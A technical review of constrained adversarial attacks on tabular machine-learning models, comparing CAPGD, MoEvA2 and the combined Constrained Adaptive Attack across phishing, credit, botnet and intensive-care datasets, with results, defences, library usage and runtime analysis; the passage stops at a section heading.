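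Both papers also give the same formula for C-PGD's shrinking steps. In 2023 the attack scaled every gradient to length 1, so under this formula it could move a row by at most a ninth of ε, or about 0.056. That limit fits the 2024 results, where C-PGD achieved almost nothing, but is very hard to reconcile with the 2023 results. When Simonetto and colleagues limited the full CAA to a distance of 0.25, the RLN phishing model kept a robust accuracy of 36.5%. If the 2023 runs followed the formula, C-PGD reduced a model with the same clean accuracy to 21.7% while moving rows less than a quarter as far. The 2023 runs therefore probably used larger steps than the formula allows.

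CAPGD also changed between the two versions. In 2023 it had one starting point and returned to the best row so far whenever it halved its step, as APGD does in AutoAttack. The 2024 algorithm adds the random starting point and no longer returns to the best row. The extra start explains only a little of the improvement, because without it the 2024 attack still reduced the RLN credit model's robust accuracy to 1.6%, compared with 26.5% in 2023.

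*Towards Adaptive Attacks on Constrained Tabular Machine Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, presented CAPGD on its own. The full 2024 paper then combined CAPGD with MoEvA2 and dropped C-PGD, which no longer contributed anything.

The finding that CAPGD covers every success of C-PGD is based on the weak 2024 version of C-PGD. A version as strong as the one from 2023 might have succeeded on a few inputs that CAPGD missed, but probably not many. The two-attack version of CAA left a lower robust accuracy than the three-attack version on four of the six models in the table, and a higher one on the other two, by 0.1 and 0.3 points. On the three CTU models in both papers, the scores are identical.

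### Letting an algorithm choose the attacks

Croce and Hein picked AutoAttack's components by hand, as Simonetto and colleagues did for CAA. Other researchers have automated the choice for image classifiers.

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses a genetic algorithm to assemble a chain of attacks. Its method is also abbreviated to CAA but is unrelated to the Constrained Adaptive Attack. The algorithm chooses which of 32 attack operations to run, in what order, with how many steps and with how large a change. It searches for chains that leave a low robust accuracy and need few gradient calculations. For one common distance measure there are seven operations, each with eight possible sizes and eight possible numbers of steps, which allows about 90 million chains of length three.

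In these chains, each attack starts from the altered image that the previous attack produced. Mao and colleagues give an example with two simple attacks, one that transforms the image spatially and one that takes a single gradient step. Running the second on the output of the first gave an error rate 26% higher than running them separately and keeping the better result. Because the changes accumulate, between attacks the method has to shrink the total change back to the allowed distance.

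AutoAttack starts each attack from the original image. In *A Multi-objective Memetic Algorithm for Auto Adversarial Attack Optimization Design*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2022) let their algorithm choose whether each attack in a sequence starts from the original image or from the output of an earlier attack.

Like AutoAttack, CAA starts each attack from the original row instead of passing one attack's output to the next. This makes sense for tables because MoEvA2 relies on starting from a row that satisfies every rule, and when CAPGD fails, the row it returns may well break some. Chaining the attacks might still help when CAPGD's output is valid and close to changing the model's decision, since MoEvA2 would have less left to do.

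Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, propose a simpler method called AutoAE. It builds a collection of separate attacks, like AutoAttack, in these steps:

1. Start with no attacks.
2. For every attack in the pool and every permitted number of iterations, calculate how many more inputs the collection would break if it included that attack.
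3. Add the option with the largest gain per extra iteration.
4. Repeat until no option breaks anything new or the next choice would exceed the iteration limit.

Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting collection of attacks breaks at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many inputs as the best possible collection from the same pool with the same number of iterations. The proof depends on diminishing returns. An attack can add only the inputs the others missed, so its contribution can shrink but never increase as the collection grows.

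They built two collections from a pool of 11 attacks, using 5,000 training images and two fairly old defended models. They then ran these collections unchanged on 45 of the strongest defences on RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers. In all but one case, the result was at least as good as those from AutoAttack and Mao and colleagues' method, and in 29 cases it was the lowest robust accuracy anyone had reported. The final collections contained only four and three attacks, so a good selection doesn't have to be large.

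The counts for CAPGD, MoEvA2 and BF* allow a rough version of the same calculation, using seconds instead of iterations. CAPGD comes first, with about 90 broken inputs per second. MoEvA2 comes second because it adds 1,310 inputs to CAPGD's total in 28 minutes, while BF* would add 362 in almost six hours. After those two, BF* would add only five more inputs. AutoAE would therefore select the same pair as Simonetto and colleagues under any reasonable time limit. Without a limit, it would also include BF* to gain those five inputs.

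An automatic method would be more useful for tabular models if it had more attacks to choose from. It could also treat different settings of one attack as separate options, such as CAPGD with 10 iterations and with 100, or MoEvA2 with a larger population. Its guarantee would still be only relative to other collections from the same pool, so even the best collection would miss a valid adversarial example that no attack in the pool can find.

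Researchers were still using the hand-picked pair in 2025, when Djilani and colleagues tested tabular foundation models with CAPGD and CAA. They chose these attacks because they wanted both gradient-based and search-based methods, and they described MoEvA2 as the state of the art among search attacks that respect the rules of tabular data.

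## Running the attack step by step

CAA is a short procedure built around the two attacks. Simonetto and colleagues give it as pseudocode that takes the rows to attack, their correct classes, the model, the rules and the allowed distance ε. It then does the following:

1. It tests the original rows and sets aside those that the model already misclassifies.
2. It runs CAPGD on the rest. CAPGD returns one altered row for each original.
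3. It tests every altered row. The row passes if it satisfies all the rules, the model gives it the wrong class, and it lies within ε of its original.
4. It saves the altered rows that pass and removes their originals from the list of targets.
5. It runs MoEvA2 on the originals that remain.
6. It applies the same test to MoEvA2's rows and saves those that pass.
7. It adds the survivors to the output unchanged.

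MoEvA2 starts from the original row and doesn't use CAPGD's failed attempt, so its result depends only on the row and on random numbers. Running MoEvA2 before CAPGD would therefore change the running time but, apart from chance, not the score.

Step 7's output contains one row for every input, so the model's accuracy on that output is its robust accuracy. A user can give the same output to a second model to see whether it also misclassifies the altered rows. The pseudocode adds rows to the output in the order they finish, without their labels. This is fine when every row belongs to the critical class, but anyone attacking several classes at once has to keep each label with its row.

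### A trace of 1,000 phishing addresses

The published rates for the TabTransformer model on the URL data show how the steps work together. Scaled to 1,000 phishing addresses, they give these counts:

| Stage | Rows going in | Misclassified at this stage | Rows left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 1,000 | 64 | 936 |
| CAPGD | 936 | 827 | 109 |
| MoEvA2 | 109 | 20 | 89 |

The robust accuracy is 89 out of 1,000, or 8.9%.

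MoEvA2 is a stronger attack than its success rate of about 18% on the rows it receives here suggests. When Simonetto and colleagues ran it by itself on all the correctly classified addresses (936 per 1,000), it broke 754, or about 81%, and left 182.

MoEvA2 fails on 182 of all 936 rows, or 19.4%. If the two attacks failed independently, it would fail on the same share of the 109 rows that survive CAPGD, leaving about 21. The actual number is 89, more than four times as many. The next table compares the actual counts with those expected under independence, assuming that MoEvA2 succeeds on the same rows whether it runs alone or inside CAA.

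| Outcome | Actual rows | Rows if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 734 | 666 |
| Only CAPGD succeeds | 93 | 161 |
| Only MoEvA2 succeeds | 20 | 88 |
| Both fail | 89 | 21 |

The rows that survive CAPGD are harder than average because it has already removed most of the easy ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 836 of the 936 rows are easy, and that CAPGD fails on 2% of these and MoEvA2 on 10%. The other 100 are hard, and the attacks fail on 92% and 95% of them, respectively. Even if the failures are independent within each group, CAPGD leaves 109 rows, MoEvA2 alone would leave 179, and the two together leave 89. The share of hard rows rises from 11% of the original list to 85% of the rows CAPGD leaves.

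Some rows are hard for both attacks because the nearest valid adversarial example is far away. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled ε to 1, CAA left only 6 of every 1,000 addresses correctly classified, down from 89, so a larger change was enough to fool the model on nearly all of the 89. Other rows are hard because the search needs more time. With ε still at 0.5 but 1,000 generations instead of 100, CAA left 38 correctly classified, so at least 51 of the 89 had a valid adversarial example within the original distance.

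Multiplying the failure rates of two attacks therefore does not predict their combined score. The 18% is also a poor measure of MoEvA2's strength, because it depends on which rows CAPGD left for it.

### What the user has to supply and decide

The rules need the most care. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) provides a notation for them that looks much like ordinary arithmetic. For example, `Feature(0) == Feature(1) + Feature(2)` requires column 0 to equal the sum of columns 1 and 2. Computers store most decimals inexactly, so the two sides of an equation rarely match to the last digit, and the user can set a tolerance for the check.

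CAPGD's repair step can recalculate a feature only if an equation has that feature alone on the left side, so the loan rule should read "instalment = formula". Swapping the two sides doesn't change the rule's meaning or the result of the final test, but it stops CAPGD from recalculating the instalment. The order of the equations can also matter, because the repair step goes through the list only once per iteration. If one equation sets the instalment and another uses the instalment to set a debt ratio, the instalment equation has to come first.

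Feature scaling determines what ε means. If loan amounts run from $0 to $40,000, an ε of 0.5 lets an attacker change the amount by up to $20,000 on the usual scale from 0 to 1, but by only 50 cents without scaling. If the scaler divides each feature by its standard deviation instead, the same ε allows a change of up to half a standard deviation. A reported ε is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scaling and the distance measure.

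The random seed affects CAPGD's random starting point and almost everything in MoEvA2. Simonetto and colleagues ran each attack with five seeds and reported the average with a 95% confidence interval, which for the phishing example is 8.9% ± 0.2. That interval covers only the variation between seeds. The test set contains at most about 1,430 phishing addresses, and a sample of that size adds an uncertainty of roughly 1.5 percentage points either way. A difference of half a point between two models could therefore be reliable for these addresses but be weak evidence of a difference on phishing addresses in general.

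Finally, the user has to decide which candidate MoEvA2 should return, because the pseudocode doesn't specify how to choose one. The search ends with a population of about 200 rows for each original row, while CAA's test takes one. The safest method is to test the whole population and then choose among the candidates that pass.

Choosing one candidate before testing them all can miss a successful attack. The candidate with the lowest score g₁ fools the model most strongly, but it may break a rule. The candidate closest to the original is often the original itself, since no other candidate can dominate a row with a distance and a penalty of zero. Any candidate that passes is enough for measuring robust accuracy. If the user also wants to try the rows on another model, the passing candidate with the lowest g₁ is probably the best choice. The closest passing candidate is better for showing how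 small a change can fool the model.

### Mistakes and how they show in the output

Before running any attack, a user can catch many errors in the rules by checking the original rows against them. Real rows should satisfy every rule, so a failure points to a mistake in the rule, a wrong column number or a scaling problem.

A missing rule is harder to notice because the original rows still pass. If the final test includes the rule but the attack doesn't, the attack produces invalid rows and the model looks too robust. Simonetto and colleagues compared attacks run with and without the rules. On the URL data, the TabTransformer model had a robust accuracy of 8.9% with the rules and 82.5% without them. The higher figure makes sense only if the final test still enforced the rules. For the STG model on the same data, the two figures were 58.0% and 59.6%, so a plausible score doesn't prove that the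 attack used the right rules.

If the rule is missing from both the attack and the final test, the model instead looks weaker than it is, because impossible rows count as successes. In the CAA experiments, leaving out the 324 ordering rules of the botnet data lowered the VIME model's robust accuracy from 40.8% to 2.4%. The only way to notice this mistake is to look at some of the successful rows and check whether they could exist.

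Rules can also conflict. For example, CAPGD's repair might calculate an instalment larger than any in the training data, which satisfies the equation but breaks the upper boundary for instalments. Such conflicts become more likely as ε grows, so robust accuracy that rises with ε can be a sign of them. For the TabTransformer credit model, Simonetto and colleagues measured 2.2% at ε = 1 and 7.1% at ε = 5. The model can't be more robust at ε = 5, because every valid adversarial example within a distance of 1 is also valid at 5. A search that fails to find adversarial examples in the larger space could produce the same pattern, so the user needs to look at the rejected rows to find the cause.

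Rounding after the validity check is another common mistake. The made-up loan model in the earlier worked example predicts a bad loan at a score of 0.5 or above. A bad $24,000 loan with 7.4 open accounts scores 0.498, so the model wrongly predicts a good loan. This row passes the final test if the test checks relations between features but not whether counts are whole numbers. When the user then rounds 7.4 to 7 to save a realistic row, the score rises to 0.51 and the model correctly predicts a bad loan.

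Rounding can also break an equation. The exact instalment on the $9,000 loan from the earlier example is about $298.9288. Saving it as $298.93 adds an error of about a tenth of a cent, which is too much if the tolerance is very strict. In both cases, the program reports more successes than the saved file contains. The remedy is to round first, then load the saved rows and run the full test on them.

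Another mistake is to compare a score from a single seed with a union over several seeds, which counts a row as broken if any run broke it. The CAA paper reports robust accuracies as averages but counts overlapping successes as unions over five runs. If MoEvA2 breaks a certain row in 30% of runs, the row survives a single run 70% of the time but all five runs only 17% of the time.

Robust accuracy that never rises as seeds are added is a sign of a union over seeds. Using a union is legitimate because an attacker may try several times, but every attack in the comparison then needs the same number of runs.

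### The public code

TabularBench is also a public Python library. It includes three attacks (CAPGD, MoEvA2 and CAA), the five network architectures from the CAA experiments, and five datasets. The CAA paper did not use the fifth dataset, a malware dataset with 24,222 features.

The package listing shows only one release, version 0.1.0. Simonetto and colleagues ask for Python 3.8.10 in their installation guide, although Python's developers stopped supporting the 3.8 series in October 2024. They also offer a Docker image, which keeps this old version separate from the rest of the user's system. The library downloads datasets automatically, but users have to download the pre-trained models themselves and put them in `data/models`.

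The quickest way to get a score is a single function call, which TabularBench's *Quickstart* gives for the STG phishing model:

```python
clean_acc, robust_acc = benchmark(
    dataset="URL",
    model="STG_Default",
    distance="L2",
    constraints=True,
)
```

The call returns only the accuracy before and after the attack. It doesn't show which rows the attack failed on or which method succeeded on the rest.

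The dataset names differ from those in the papers. Simonetto and colleagues load the credit data as `lcld_v2_iid` in one example and list it as `lcld_time` in another. The names suggest that the first is split randomly and the second by date. The paper describes a random split, so `lcld_v2_iid` is probably the one to use to reproduce its results.

For more control, or to attack a new model, the user can call the class `ConstrainedAutoAttack` directly. With the arguments in the documentation, the settings from the CAA paper look like this:

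```python
attack = ConstrainedAutoAttack(
    constraints=constraints,
    constraints_eval=constraints,
    scaler=scaler,
    model=model,
    model_objective=model,
    norm="L2",
    eps=0.5,
    steps=10,
    n_gen=100,
    n_offsprings=100,
    seed=0,
)
x_adv = attack(x, y)
```

The attack uses the rules in `constraints`, while the final test uses those in `constraints_eval`. Keeping them separate lets researchers study an attacker who doesn't know all the rules, but it also makes it easy to pass an incomplete set by accident. The code currently supports only two classes.

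TabularBench's defaults for `norm` and `eps` differ from those in the CAA paper, so it is best to always set both. The class defaults to the L∞ distance, which limits the change in each feature separately, and an ε of 8/255 (about 0.031). This limit is common for images, where a pixel has 256 brightness levels. On tabular data, a whole-number feature can't change under this limit unless its range covers at least 32 steps, so a count of open accounts from 0 to 20 would stay fixed.

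On the phishing data, moving all 63 features by 0.031 gives an L2 distance of only about 0.25. The default attacker is therefore no stronger than one with an L2 budget of 0.25. Against that budget, TabTransformer kept a robust accuracy of 31.5% instead of 8.9%. A surprisingly high robust accuracy may mean that the user forgot to change the defaults.

The documentation gives conflicting defaults for some parameters. The function signature for CAA sets `eps` to 0.031, `eps_margin` to 0.01 and `seed` to `None`, while the parameter descriptions below it list 0.3, 0.05 and 0. Setting all three explicitly avoids the ambiguity. `eps_margin` probably reserves a little of the allowed distance so that a final repair or a rounding error doesn't push a row past ε.

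`ConstrainedAutoAttack` has no setting for the size of MoEvA2's population, which matters because longer searches can lose successes if the population is small. The separate `Moeva2` class has this setting, called `n_pop`. A user can combine `Moeva2` with CAPGD through `ConstrainedMultiAttack`, which runs any list of two or more attacks and gives each one only the rows that the earlier ones failed to break.

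Users can add a new attack to the sequence with the same class. According to TabularBench's *Attacks* page, the new attack should follow the structure of TorchAttacks, a library of attacks written mainly for image models. It should also count successes with TabularBench's `ObjectiveCalculator`, so that it has to pass the same validity test as CAPGD and MoEvA2.

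## How much attack success the combination adds

On most models, running both attacks lowers robust accuracy by a few percentage points more than running just one. The gain is far larger when one of the attacks fails, and a tester can't always predict which one will fail.

Simonetto and colleagues ran CAPGD, MoEvA2 and CAA against all 20 of their models, with five random seeds and an allowed distance of 0.5. The table gives the average robust accuracy in percent. The last column compares CAA with the better of CAPGD and MoEvA2 on that model.

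| Dataset | Model | Before attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | Gain over the better single attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| URL | RLN | 94.4 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| URL | VIME | 92.5 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 6.8 |
| URL | STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 0.2 |
| URL | TabNet | 93.4 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 6.5 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
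| LCLD | RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 1.8 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0 |
| CTU | RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 0 |
| CTU | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 0 |
| CTU | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0 |
| CTU | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
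| WIDS | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 2.1 |
| WIDS | RLN | 77.5 | 61.8 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 0.9 |
| WIDS | VIME | 72.3 | 51.4 | 59.4 | 50.3 | 1.1 |
| WIDS | STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 1.3 |
| WIDS | TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

### Typical gains

Simonetto and colleagues highlight the largest gains, 96.1 percentage points over CAPGD and 21.7 over MoEvA2. (Their abstract gives the second figure as 21.9, which doesn't match their results.) The median gains across the 20 models are much smaller, about 2 points over CAPGD and about 4 over MoEvA2. Mean gains would be misleading because two botnet models, TabNet and VIME, account for two-thirds of the total gain over CAPGD.

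Without the five botnet models, the median gain over CAPGD is still 2 points, but the median gain over MoEvA2 rises to 6.8 points.

CAPGD did better than MoEvA2 on 10 models and worse on 8, although two of those differences are tiny. Neither attack succeeded on the other two models. A tester who always ran the same single attack would therefore use the weaker one about half the time. If the tester already knew the better attack for each model, adding the other would gain a median of only 1 point and at most 6.8, so most of CAA's advantage comes from not having to guess which attack is better.

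On a few models, the two attacks together break clearly more than either does alone. CAPGD and MoEvA2 reduce the VIME phishing model's accuracy to almost the same level, 56.3% and 56.5%, but CAA reduces it to 49.5% because the two attacks break different addresses. On the TabNet intensive-care model, MoEvA2 broke almost half of the rows that survived CAPGD. On the STG phishing model, by contrast, the difference between 58.2% and 58.0% is well within the variation between seeds.

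### The two largest gains

Neither of the two largest gains shows the attacks working together. The 96.1-point gain is on the TabNet botnet model, where MoEvA2 succeeded on every example and CAPGD on none. The 21.7-point gain is on the VIME credit model, where CAPGD's repair step gives it a large lead over MoEvA2. Adding MoEvA2 to CAPGD on that model lowered the score by only 0.2 points.

On the botnet data, the rules do more to stop CAPGD than the networks do. Simonetto and colleagues showed this by attacking the models again with only some of the 360 rules in force. These are CAPGD's results on TabNet:

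| Rules in force | Robust accuracy under CAPGD |
|---|---|
| All 360 | 96.1% |
| Only the equation for packets sent | 96.1% |
| Only the equation for packets received | 96.1% |
| Only the 324 orderings | 95.3% |
| A random half of the orderings | 84.5% |
| A random tenth of the orderings | 43.0% |
| Only the 34 packet-size limits | 31.4% |

Either equation alone stops CAPGD completely, and the orderings nearly do. Dropping any one group of rules from the full set therefore made no difference, because the remaining groups still blocked the attack. CTU is the only one of the four datasets with rules this complex, so it is weak evidence of how CAPGD would do on other data of this kind.

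### Seventeen wins or nineteen

The abstract of the CAA paper reports that CAA outperforms all existing attacks in 17 of the 20 settings, but the results section reports that it performs best in all cases except one.

CAA loses once, to BF*, by 0.6 points on the STG credit model. On the TabTransformer and STG botnet models, no attack succeeded on any row, so CAA ties for the best score without outperforming anything. Subtracting the loss and these two ties from 20 gives 17. Simonetto and colleagues don't explain their count, but this is the most natural way to reconcile the two statements.

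A stricter count would give 14, since CAA only equals MoEvA2, an existing attack, on the other three botnet models. CAA's loss to BF* is very small compared with its largest win over BF*, which is 84.3 points on the TabTransformer phishing model.

Djilani and colleagues later reran CAPGD and CAA on the 15 models outside the botnet data, and every CAA score was within 2.4 points of the original. CAPGD's score on the TabTransformer credit model rose from 27.1% to 36.9%, but CAA's fell from 7.9% to 5.6%, so MoEvA2 evidently made up for the weaker gradient attack. The rerun shows that the results are stable, but it isn't an independent check, because the CAA paper's three authors all took part and the team reused the TabularBench models.

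### Models trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training is the standard defence. During training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model, usually with PGD, and trains it to classify the altered rows correctly. In 2023, Simonetto and colleagues trained nine models this way. Their altered rows ignored the rules of the data, which makes them cheaper to produce. They then attacked the models with the earlier, three-attack version of CAA:

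| Defended model | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 81.4 | 56.8 | 56.7 |
| URL, RLN | 82.1 | 56.3 | 56.2 |
| URL, VIME | 79.6 | 70.0 | 69.7 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 73.5 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| LCLD, RLN | 70.1 | 66.2 | 66.1 |
| LCLD, VIME | 51.7 | 22.6 | 14.7 |
| CTU, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| CTU, RLN | 97.3 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

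After the defence, CAA's score is within half a point of MoEvA2's on eight of the nine models. Before the defence, CAA beat MoEvA2 by 7 to 11 points on the three phishing models.

This is likely because the defence trains the model on examples produced by a gradient attack, so the model mainly learns to resist gradient attacks. On the RLN phishing model, adversarial training raised the score under CAPGD from 26.6% to 82.1%, but it raised the score under MoEvA2 only from 23.6% to 56.3%. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, lists vulnerability to adversarial training as a general limitation of white-box attacks, which need access to the model's internals.

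The exception is the VIME credit model, where CAA beat MoEvA2 by 7.9 points. The defence raised that model's score under CAA only from 6.6% to 14.7%, so the gradient attacks could still succeed on many loans where MoEvA2 failed.

Where the defence works, then, CAPGD adds almost nothing to MoEvA2's success, but MoEvA2 can add much more to CAPGD's. In Djilani and colleagues' tests on defended phishing models, CAPGD alone left RLN at 81.3% and TabTransformer at 81.0%, while the two-attack version of CAA left them at 52.3% and 52.9%. A developer who tested only with CAPGD would have overestimated the robustness of both models by almost 30 points. On the credit and intensive-care data, the gap between CAPGD and CAA was less than 3 points for these two architectures and VIME.

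Simonetto and colleagues also measured in 2024 how much adversarial training helps against the two-attack version. The next table gives robust accuracy under CAA without the defence and with it, for the three architectures whose accuracy on unaltered rows changed by less than 5 points on every dataset:

| Dataset | TabTransformer | RLN | VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 8.9 → 56.7 | 10.8 → 56.2 | 49.5 → 69.8 |
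| LCLD | 7.9 → 70.3 | 0.0 → 63.0 | 2.4 → 10.4 |
| CTU | 95.3 → 95.3 | 94.0 → 97.1 | 40.8 → 94.0 |
| WIDS | 45.9 → 65.1 | 60.9 → 66.6 | 50.3 → 52.1 |

The benefit varies enormously. Adversarial training raised the TabTransformer credit model's score by 62 points and the VIME intensive-care model's by less than 2.

The other two architectures are harder to judge because the defence damaged several of their models. After adversarial training, TabNet detected none of the bad loans and 0.2% of the botnet traffic, and STG detected 15.6% of the bad loans. Attacking these models measures very little because they make almost no correct predictions to overturn.

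Other models failed in the opposite direction, which is easier to miss because their scores under attack improved. Adversarial training raised TabNet's score under CAA from 11.0% to 91.8% on the phishing data and from 5.3% to 58.4% on the intensive-care data. But the precision and recall figures that Simonetto and colleagues published with TabularBench imply that the phishing model now flags about 59% of legitimate addresses, up from about 5%. The intensive-care model predicts death for nearly every patient, and only 9% of those predictions are right.

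The STG phishing model is a milder case. Its robust accuracy under CAA rose from 58.0% to 90.0%, while its false alarms rose from roughly 9% to 22% of legitimate addresses. Some of the gain is probably real robustness, but we can't tell from robust accuracy alone how much comes from the model flagging more addresses overall.

### CAA as the yardstick in TabularBench

TabularBench is the largest set of CAA results so far, with more than 200 models on five tasks. Simonetto and colleagues trained the same five architectures with and without adversarial training. They also trained the architectures with extra data from six sources. Five of these are generative models that learn the distribution of the training data, and each produced 100 synthetic rows for every real one. The sixth, CutMix, builds a new row that takes half its features from one row and the rest from another row of the same class.

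Extra data can change robustness a lot while leaving ordinary accuracy alone. The RLN phishing model shows this well:

| Extra training data | Before attack | CAA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 10.8 |
| From CTGAN | 94.2 | 21.9 |
| From GOGGLE | 93.6 | 3.9 |

CTGAN and GOGGLE differ by 18 points under CAA, although their accuracy before the attack gives a developer no reason to prefer CTGAN.

Combining extra data with adversarial training protected some models that adversarial training alone had not. Adding CutMix raised the VIME credit model's accuracy under CAA from 10.4% to 52.9%. Its accuracy before the attack fell from 65.5% to 57.0%, but CAA then reduced it by only 4 points. No source of extra data was best in every case, but CutMix, the simplest, gave the best result in 7 of the 20 combinations of architecture and dataset.

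On the credit data, the correlation between accuracy before the attack and robust accuracy was 0.15 for ordinary training and 0.76 for adversarial training. These correlations are only limited evidence that more accurate models are more robust, because both accuracies are measured only on bad loans, and a model that flags more loans of every kind tends to do better on both.

Some of the highest scores in these experiments are meaningless for the same reason. With adversarial training and CTGAN data, RLN, TabNet and VIME all reached 100% robust accuracy on the intensive-care data, and the same figures appear in the CAA paper's comparison of defences. All three models predict death for every patient, so no attack can make them miss a death, but their overall accuracy is 9%. Simonetto and colleagues leave collapsed models out of the main TabularBench analysis, but a reader who takes the best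 score from the full tables could easily pick one.

On the fifth task, malware detection, CAA lowered the accuracy of the five undefended models by at most 2 points, and Simonetto and colleagues describe the models as completely robust. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Most of the dataset's 24,222 features appear in every rule, so the attack may be failing to find valid rows, as CAPGD does on the botnet data.

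### Tabular foundation models

The combination has increased attack success most on tabular foundation models, which are pre-trained networks that take labelled rows as part of their input. Djilani and colleagues attacked two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, using the same settings as the CAA paper and giving each model up to 10,000 labelled rows as context. They left out the botnet and malware data because these models can handle only about 500 features.

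| Model | Dataset | Before attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | URL | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | LCLD | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | WIDS | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | URL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| TabICL | LCLD | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| TabICL | WIDS | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |

CAA's gain over CAPGD ranges from 8 to 63 points, with a median of 16. The median gain is 1.5 points for the five ordinary architectures in the same study, on the same three datasets.

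On the phishing data, TabICL looks like the most robust of the seven neural networks under CAPGD alone, but it comes fourth under CAA, behind STG, VIME and TabPFNv2. Gradients may be a poor guide for attacking models like TabICL because they have to pass through elaborate preprocessing and attention to thousands of other rows, but the study doesn't test this explanation. It also doesn't include MoEvA2 on its own, so it can't show whether CAPGD contributes anything here.

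Djilani and colleagues then tried two defences. Adversarial fine-tuning updates the model's weights, much like ordinary adversarial training. Adversarial in-context learning keeps the weights fixed and changes the labelled rows given to the model as context. It attacks some of these rows, replaces the originals with the altered versions without changing their labels, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds.

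The second defence worked better, but only with the right attack inside it. These are the phishing results:

| Model | Attack used to build the defence | Score under CAPGD | Score under CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | No defence | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | CAPGD | 94.7 | 25.9 |
| TabPFNv2 | CAA | 96.1 | 69.4 |
| TabICL | No defence | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| TabICL | CAPGD | 95.8 | 31.0 |
| TabICL | CAA | 97.0 | 75.6 |

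The TabPFNv2 result is the best argument for combining the attacks. A developer who used CAPGD both to build the defence and to test it would see robust accuracy double to almost 95%, but under CAA the defended model is hardly any more robust than the original.

The defences built with CAA deserve some of the same suspicion, because they may have learned to resist the particular changes that CAPGD and MoEvA2 make, and the study tests them with those same two attacks. A different kind of attack would be a fairer test.

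### Attacking one model through another

CAPGD can't attack decision trees, so on a random forest CAA is just MoEvA2. The combination can still help indirectly, because rows altered to fool a neural network can also fool a tree model. Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA on their neural networks and gave the altered rows to tree models trained on the same data. On the credit data, the random forest's robust accuracy was 22.3% under direct attack, but only 5.3% on the rows from the most effective neural network.

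Djilani and colleagues found the same pattern in their own runs. The direct attack reduced the credit forest's accuracy to 27.5%, while rows from the VIME network reduced it to 6.5%. The VIME rows also worked slightly better than a direct attack against TabICL, reducing its accuracy to 8.8% compared with about 10%.

Borrowing rows doesn't work everywhere. In the 2024 tests on the phishing data, the direct attack reduced the forest's accuracy to 52.7%, while the best borrowed rows reduced it only to 72.4%. Still, checking whether borrowed rows fool another model takes only one prediction per row.

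### A newer rival

*CaFA* (2025), an attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, mines the rules from the data instead of asking an expert to write them. It then runs a gradient attack adapted to tables and uses a logic solver to change the resulting row so that it satisfies the rules. In the 2021 experiments, rows repaired this way no longer fooled the model, so CaFA adds heuristics meant to preserve the misclassification.

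Djilani and colleagues chose CAA over CaFA for their study because, they explain, CaFA's rule-mining step can't handle as many rules as their datasets have. They therefore have no figures on whether CaFA would succeed on rows where CAA fails. A fair comparison would also have to give both attacks the same rules, since a row that satisfies the mined rules may violate the expert's rules, and vice versa.

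## How much time running CAPGD first saves

Attacking all 20 models in the 2024 experiments took about 28 minutes with MoEvA2 alone and 21 minutes with CAA, so running CAPGD first saved a quarter of the time. The change in run time for individual models ranged from an 80% reduction to a 16% increase, depending mainly on how many rows CAPGD broke before MoEvA2 started.

### The cost of two attacks in sequence

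Let G be the time CAPGD needs for all the correctly classified rows, M the time MoEvA2 would need for the same rows, and s the share of rows that survive CAPGD. If MoEvA2 takes equally long on every row, CAA takes

T = G + s · M + o

where o is overhead, such as testing the altered rows and handing the survivors to the second attack.

On the TabTransformer phishing model, CAPGD takes 1 second and MOEVA, the evolutionary attack, takes 75 seconds. CAPGD lowers accuracy from 93.6% to 10.9%, which leaves 10.9/93.6, or about 12%, of the correctly classified examples for MOEVA. Without overhead, CAA should take 1 + 0.116 × 75, or about 10 seconds.

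T is at least s · M, so CAA can be at most 1/s times as fast as MoEvA2. For a fivefold speed-up, CAPGD must break at least 80% of the rows.

CAA is faster than MoEvA2 alone when T is less than M, which means

1 − s > (G + o) / M

The left side is the share of rows that CAPGD breaks. Simonetto and colleagues describe CAPGD as 75 times faster than MoEvA2, but that matches only their most favourable models. Over all 20 models, CAPGD's total time is 23 times shorter. Without overhead, running CAPGD first would therefore save as much time as it takes if it broke a little over 4% of the rows. With the average overhead in the published times, about 9 seconds per model, it would need to break closer to 15%.

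### Which attack should go first

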